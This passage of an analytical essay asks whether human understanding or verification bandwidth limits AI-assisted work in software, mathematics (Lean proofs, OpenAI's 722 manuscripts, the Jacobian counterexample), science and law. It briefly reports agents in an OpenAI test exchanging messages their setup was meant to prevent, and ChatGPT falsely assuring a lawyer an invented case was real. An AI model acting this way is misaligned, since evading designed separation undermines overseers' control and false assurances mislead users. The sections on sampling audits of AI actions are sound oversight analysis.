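As with Meta's RADAR, people could check a random sample of the actions the assistant passed as safe, but the sample would have to be large. If they examined 300 actions and found none harmful, the true share of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the share is below one in 10,000, they would have to examine about 30,000 actions and find none harmful, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds each. If they recognised only half of the harmful actions, they would have to examine twice as many. A company could do this once, but it would have to repeat the check for every new model.

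Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter version of asking developers to explain a sample of changes without help from AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work and question everyone responsible for it. If the team together can't explain how the work was done and how it behaves, they have to stop developing it until they can. The proposal is for AI companies, but the shop could ask whoever ordered the refunds which customers qualified and how the agent identified them.

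An audit takes a few people's time and doesn't depend on a trustworthy assistant. It could also encourage people to keep up with their agents' work, because they might have to explain it. But people can understand how a system should behave without knowing what it did. Someone could correctly explain how OpenAI's test was supposed to keep its agents apart and not know that 1,200 of them were exchanging messages.

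## Does the same constraint hold in mathematics, science and other knowledge work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that once machines can do most tasks cheaply, growth across the whole economy, not just in software, depends on "human verification bandwidth", people's capacity to confirm that work is right and take responsibility for it.

### Two costs and four zones

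Their model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the available computing power and recorded knowledge, so it falls as both of those grow. The cost to verify the result is

```
expert's wage × delay before the truth shows / expert's experience
```

The delay before a result is known is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee the result. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 1. Verification costs $10 if the result is known after six minutes, and $400,000 if it takes two years, or about 4,000 working hours. An expert with twice the experience would halve both costs at the same wage, but would raise them by half at three times the wage.

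Catalini and colleagues count the whole 4,000-hour delay, even though nobody spends it working, because the expert has to answer for any mistake until it comes to light. Their formula has no separate term for reading time, so it assigns the same verification time to a four-line diff and a thousand-line diff if their faults surface equally fast. It therefore describes the problem of slow feedback better than the problem of reviewing long pull requests.

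A firm automates a task if that costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to verify it if the check costs less than a set budget. Those two limits divide tasks into four zones. For the online shop, they might look like this:

| Task | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting prices into euros | Yes | Yes | Safe industrial |
| Writing a five-year business strategy | Yes | No | Runaway risk |
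| Repairing a leaking roof | No | Yes | Human artisan |
| Winning back a supplier's trust | No | No | Pure tacit |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply and people can afford to verify, which here is one in four. The measurability gap is the share that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Here both shares are one half, so the gap is zero, even though nobody can check the strategy. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but use the gap anyway, because the flaw disappears as machines become able to do everything. If agents could do all four tasks cheaply, the gap would be one half, equal to the share that nobody could verify.

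The paper derives the gap from equations, and nobody has measured it. Complexity and experience have no agreed units, and the paper's graphs of a widening gap use illustrative values.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because computing is getting cheaper and agents are taking over the work that juniors learn from. In the simplest version of their model, a person's experience levels off at the share of time they spend on work and practice, divided by the share of their knowledge they forget each year. If people spend 40% of their time on this work and 10% on practice, and forget 10% a year, experience levels off at 5. If agents then take over three-quarters of the work, it falls to 2, and each check costs 2.5 times as much. More practice in simulations could make up for the loss.

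### Verification or judgement?

According to Catalini and colleagues, the binding constraint is "not comprehension but verification bandwidth". A manager who can judge one agent's work well doesn't have time to judge the work of a hundred. They add that people can safely use a result without knowing how an agent reached it, as long as they can check it. This seems to contradict the strong form of the claim, that human understanding is the real limit.

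The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their model stops counting a check as human verification once a machine can run it, as with an automated test. Human verification then means noticing the cases that existing measures miss, which in the model depends on experience. A developer who foresees the $103.80 order before any test covers it is verifying in this sense, and needs to understand the checkout to do it. The definition also makes the claim partly true by construction. It excludes every check a machine can do, so human verification will always look like the part that machines can't replace.

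Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, put judgement at the centre instead. They separate "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise that something is worth starting or improving, from "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given situation. In their model, better tools for carrying out work always make opportunity judgement more valuable, but not necessarily payoff judgement. At the shop, it takes opportunity judgement to notice that customers keep abandoning $90 baskets, and payoff judgement to decide whether free delivery should depend on the price before or after the discount.

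Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will acquire both abilities by searching through possibilities and simulating their consequences, but that verification will remain a constraint. The reasoning behind this forecast may apply to verification too, since an agent that can simulate customers well enough to choose the best delivery rule can probably also check somebody else's choice.

The two theories make different predictions about a field where verification becomes nearly free. If verification is the limit, people should soon matter very little there, whereas if judgement is the limit, the field will still need people to choose problems and recognise which results are worth pursuing. Mathematics is now close enough to that situation to test the theories.

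### 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This used to take so much work that few did it for their own research. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that AI has made it practical, and gives instructions to any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model.

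As recently as February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described the correctness of such research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that took about $2,000 of computing to find. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

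On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one had also invalidated a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

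According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones had none. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it sounds, because all three had the same error and about 55% of all the papers had no code.

Lean code also doesn't always cover a paper's main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's count that the code never states the main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only an intermediate result, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did more. Xena adds that people should run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that in November nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

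Even complete code has the same weakness as the shop's refund rules, so it needs a reader who can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" in Lean as "odd", the proof would be trivial, since any even number is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproven.

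Checking statements still takes far less time than checking papers. OpenAI's August results averaged about 25 pages each. If the October papers are of similar length, they total 18,000 pages, which would take one person about nine years to read at a page an hour. Reading 290 formal statements at half an hour each would take less than a month.

### Digesting a correct answer

In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Suppose that near every input, nobody could confuse two different inputs by looking at their outputs. The conjecture held that no two inputs anywhere could then share an output. The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and produces three others:

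```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm by hand in a few minutes. The rest of the check is a longer calculation showing that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which guarantees that nearby inputs never share an output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

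So people knew almost immediately that the answer was right, but not why such a map should exist. A day later the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) on his blog, where he wrote that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients vanish (the post mistakenly gives 1,299), but three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

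Tao's explanation starts from school algebra. The cubic x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is the product of (x − 1), (x − 2) and (x − 3). There are therefore three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic one:

```
(x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6)
(x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3)
(x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2)
```

Multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic one is a map, and here three inputs give the same output. But someone who knows that the linear factor is close to (x − 1) can tell which of the three it was. The map can therefore be reversed near a given input but not overall, as a counterexample requires. Tao then restricts the map to a carefully chosen set of factor pairs, which turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this equivalence by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

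People can also disagree about when they have understood something. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the map but describes explaining its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction recovers the same coefficients, but a reader may still want to know why they had to be those numbers.

In this case, understanding came only a day or so after verification, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. This delay was hardly a severe bottleneck. But the problem was famous, the answer fitted on three lines, and one of the world's best-known mathematicians wanted to explain it. Few of the 372 problems in the October release will get that kind of attention.

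According to OpenAI, people also prepared the manuscripts for its August results, working with the same model that had found the arguments. Lean can check a proof without a readable manuscript, so this work is useful mainly because other people will read the proofs.

### What is still scarce once a proof is checked?

Whether understanding limits mathematics depends on what mathematics is supposed to produce. If the goal is true theorems, the October release is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim, because a model proved results faster than anyone could study them. The three withdrawn papers also suggest that machine results can build on one another before people understand them, although in this case doing so spread an error.

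If mathematics aims to help people understand why things are true, checked proofs are a means to that understanding, and understanding is almost by definition the constraint. A group of professional mathematicians took this view in a statement the day after the release. According to 金融界, the group called the simultaneous publication of over 700 documents a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Tao reposted the statement.

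Third, understanding may matter because it leads to further results. Tao's account of the counterexample suggests other products of polynomials to try, which the formula alone does not. But a model might find those without a human explanation, and nobody has measured whether results that people understand lead to more progress than results they don't.

Mathematical work clearly still requires human judgement. People supplied OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems, and the announcement of the Jacobian counterexample credits a mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' emphasis on recognising opportunities. But many open problems were already on published lists, so choosing them took little new judgement. A harder test would be whether models can pose questions that mathematicians later find important.

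Organising the results also takes judgement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into a form that computers can check, but warn that rushing it would probably do "lasting damage". A badly chosen definition can pass every check and still be awkward for everyone who builds on it, much like the patches that ruined Naur's compiler.

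Someone also remains responsible for the results. In August OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). Its critics wanted it to meet the other standards of academic work. Lean can't check some of these, such as whether a paper gives earlier researchers proper credit. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and clearer exposition in later releases.

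### When the check is an experiment

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Suppose an AI writes a paper reporting that chatbots improved pupils' exam results over a school year. A peer reviewer, an expert who judges the paper for a journal, can check the statistics and look for design flaws in an afternoon. But the reviewer sees only a description of the trial, so careful reading may not reveal that the data are wrong or invented. Fluent writing can make a bad trial hard to notice, just as polished code can make a bug hard to notice. The surest check is to run another trial, which takes another school year.

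Errors can spread widely in that time. In May 2025 a journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. The journal later retracted it over doubts about the findings, after other work had cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts lasted a day and invalidated two dependent papers.

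Science Chronicle (2025) reports a study of COVID-19 papers in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints, which are posted before peer review, and 139 days for peer-reviewed articles. COVID-19 papers received unusual scrutiny, and the figures leave out faulty papers that nobody has retracted. They also predate the current volume of AI-written research. Still, they suggest that approval by reviewers doesn't make the remaining errors surface quickly, and that open criticism after publication may help.

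AI can increase the number of manuscripts much faster than the number of reviewers, so journals face the same queue as software teams. Even without that queue, a reviewer who understood the trial perfectly would have to wait a school year for the second result. In such fields the limit may be access to pupils, patients or laboratory equipment, rather than reading time or understanding. Catalini and colleagues' formula captures this delay well, but calling it a shortage of human verification obscures the difference between waiting for an expert to be free and waiting for an experiment to finish.

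### When a lawyer signs

Some checks on a legal filing take much longer than others. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawsuit against an airline, lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

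A lawyer can confirm that a cited court decision exists in about a minute by looking it up in a legal database. For a brief with 30 citations, that takes half an hour, and software could do most of it. Checking that the decisions support the argument requires reading them, which might take 15 hours. The lawyer may not know whether the argument is any good until a judge rules months later.

Invented citations are poor evidence that understanding is scarce, because they get through when somebody skips a quick check that needs hardly any legal knowledge. A real decision that an AI has subtly misread is a better example, because only someone who understands the law and the case is likely to notice the mistake.

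Penalties affect how much checking people do. If checking a brief costs $200 and the only penalty for an invented citation is $5,000, the check pays for itself when the chance of being caught with one is above 4%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case lowers that threshold. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, liability raises the budget for verification in this way. Courts also have an advantage over journals because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, while a peer reviewer usually gains nothing by finding one.

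Contracts lack that advantage at first. If an AI drafts a clause that fails to cover a supplier's bankruptcy, both sides may sign it and discover the problem five years later, though an experienced lawyer might have foreseen it in ten minutes.

### What makes the claim true in a field?

Three features account for most of the differences between these cases:

| Work | When an error shows | Cost of an error | Formal check |
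|---|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | Seconds | Low if caught before others build on it | Yes, for the stated theorem |
| Citation in a court filing | Minutes, if someone looks | A fine or a lost case | Only that the decision exists |
| Trial of a teaching method | Months or years | Bad policy for many pupils | None |
| Contract clause | Years, or never | Possibly the whole value of the deal | Little beyond consistency |

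When feedback is slow, people can't rely on trial and error, so somebody has to predict mistakes, and that takes understanding. But slow feedback also makes understanding harder to acquire. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only in fairly regular environments where people have had the chance to learn from results. The cost formula treats delay and experience as separate, but a long delay can prevent experts from gaining useful experience. For a five-year business strategy, for example, hiring someone with a deeper understanding may help less than the formula implies, because nobody may be able to predict the result.

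Whether a lack of understanding matters depends on how much harm an error could do. A mistaken plan for a shop window does little harm, so the owner can try it and see. A contract clause that could lose a company its main supplier deserves an expert's time, even if most clauses are fine.

After a formal check of a proof, people only have to judge the statement it proves. How much understanding that takes depends on how well a short statement can capture what they want. A short statement can capture the Jacobian conjecture, but none can fully capture what makes an education good or a contract fair.

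The claim is therefore strongest for work such as drafting contracts or designing payment rules, where mistakes surface late and do a lot of harm, no formal check covers what people care about, and an expert can still foresee problems. It is weakest for work that can be checked quickly and completely. In experimental science and in strategy, the limit may be how quickly real-world results arrive.
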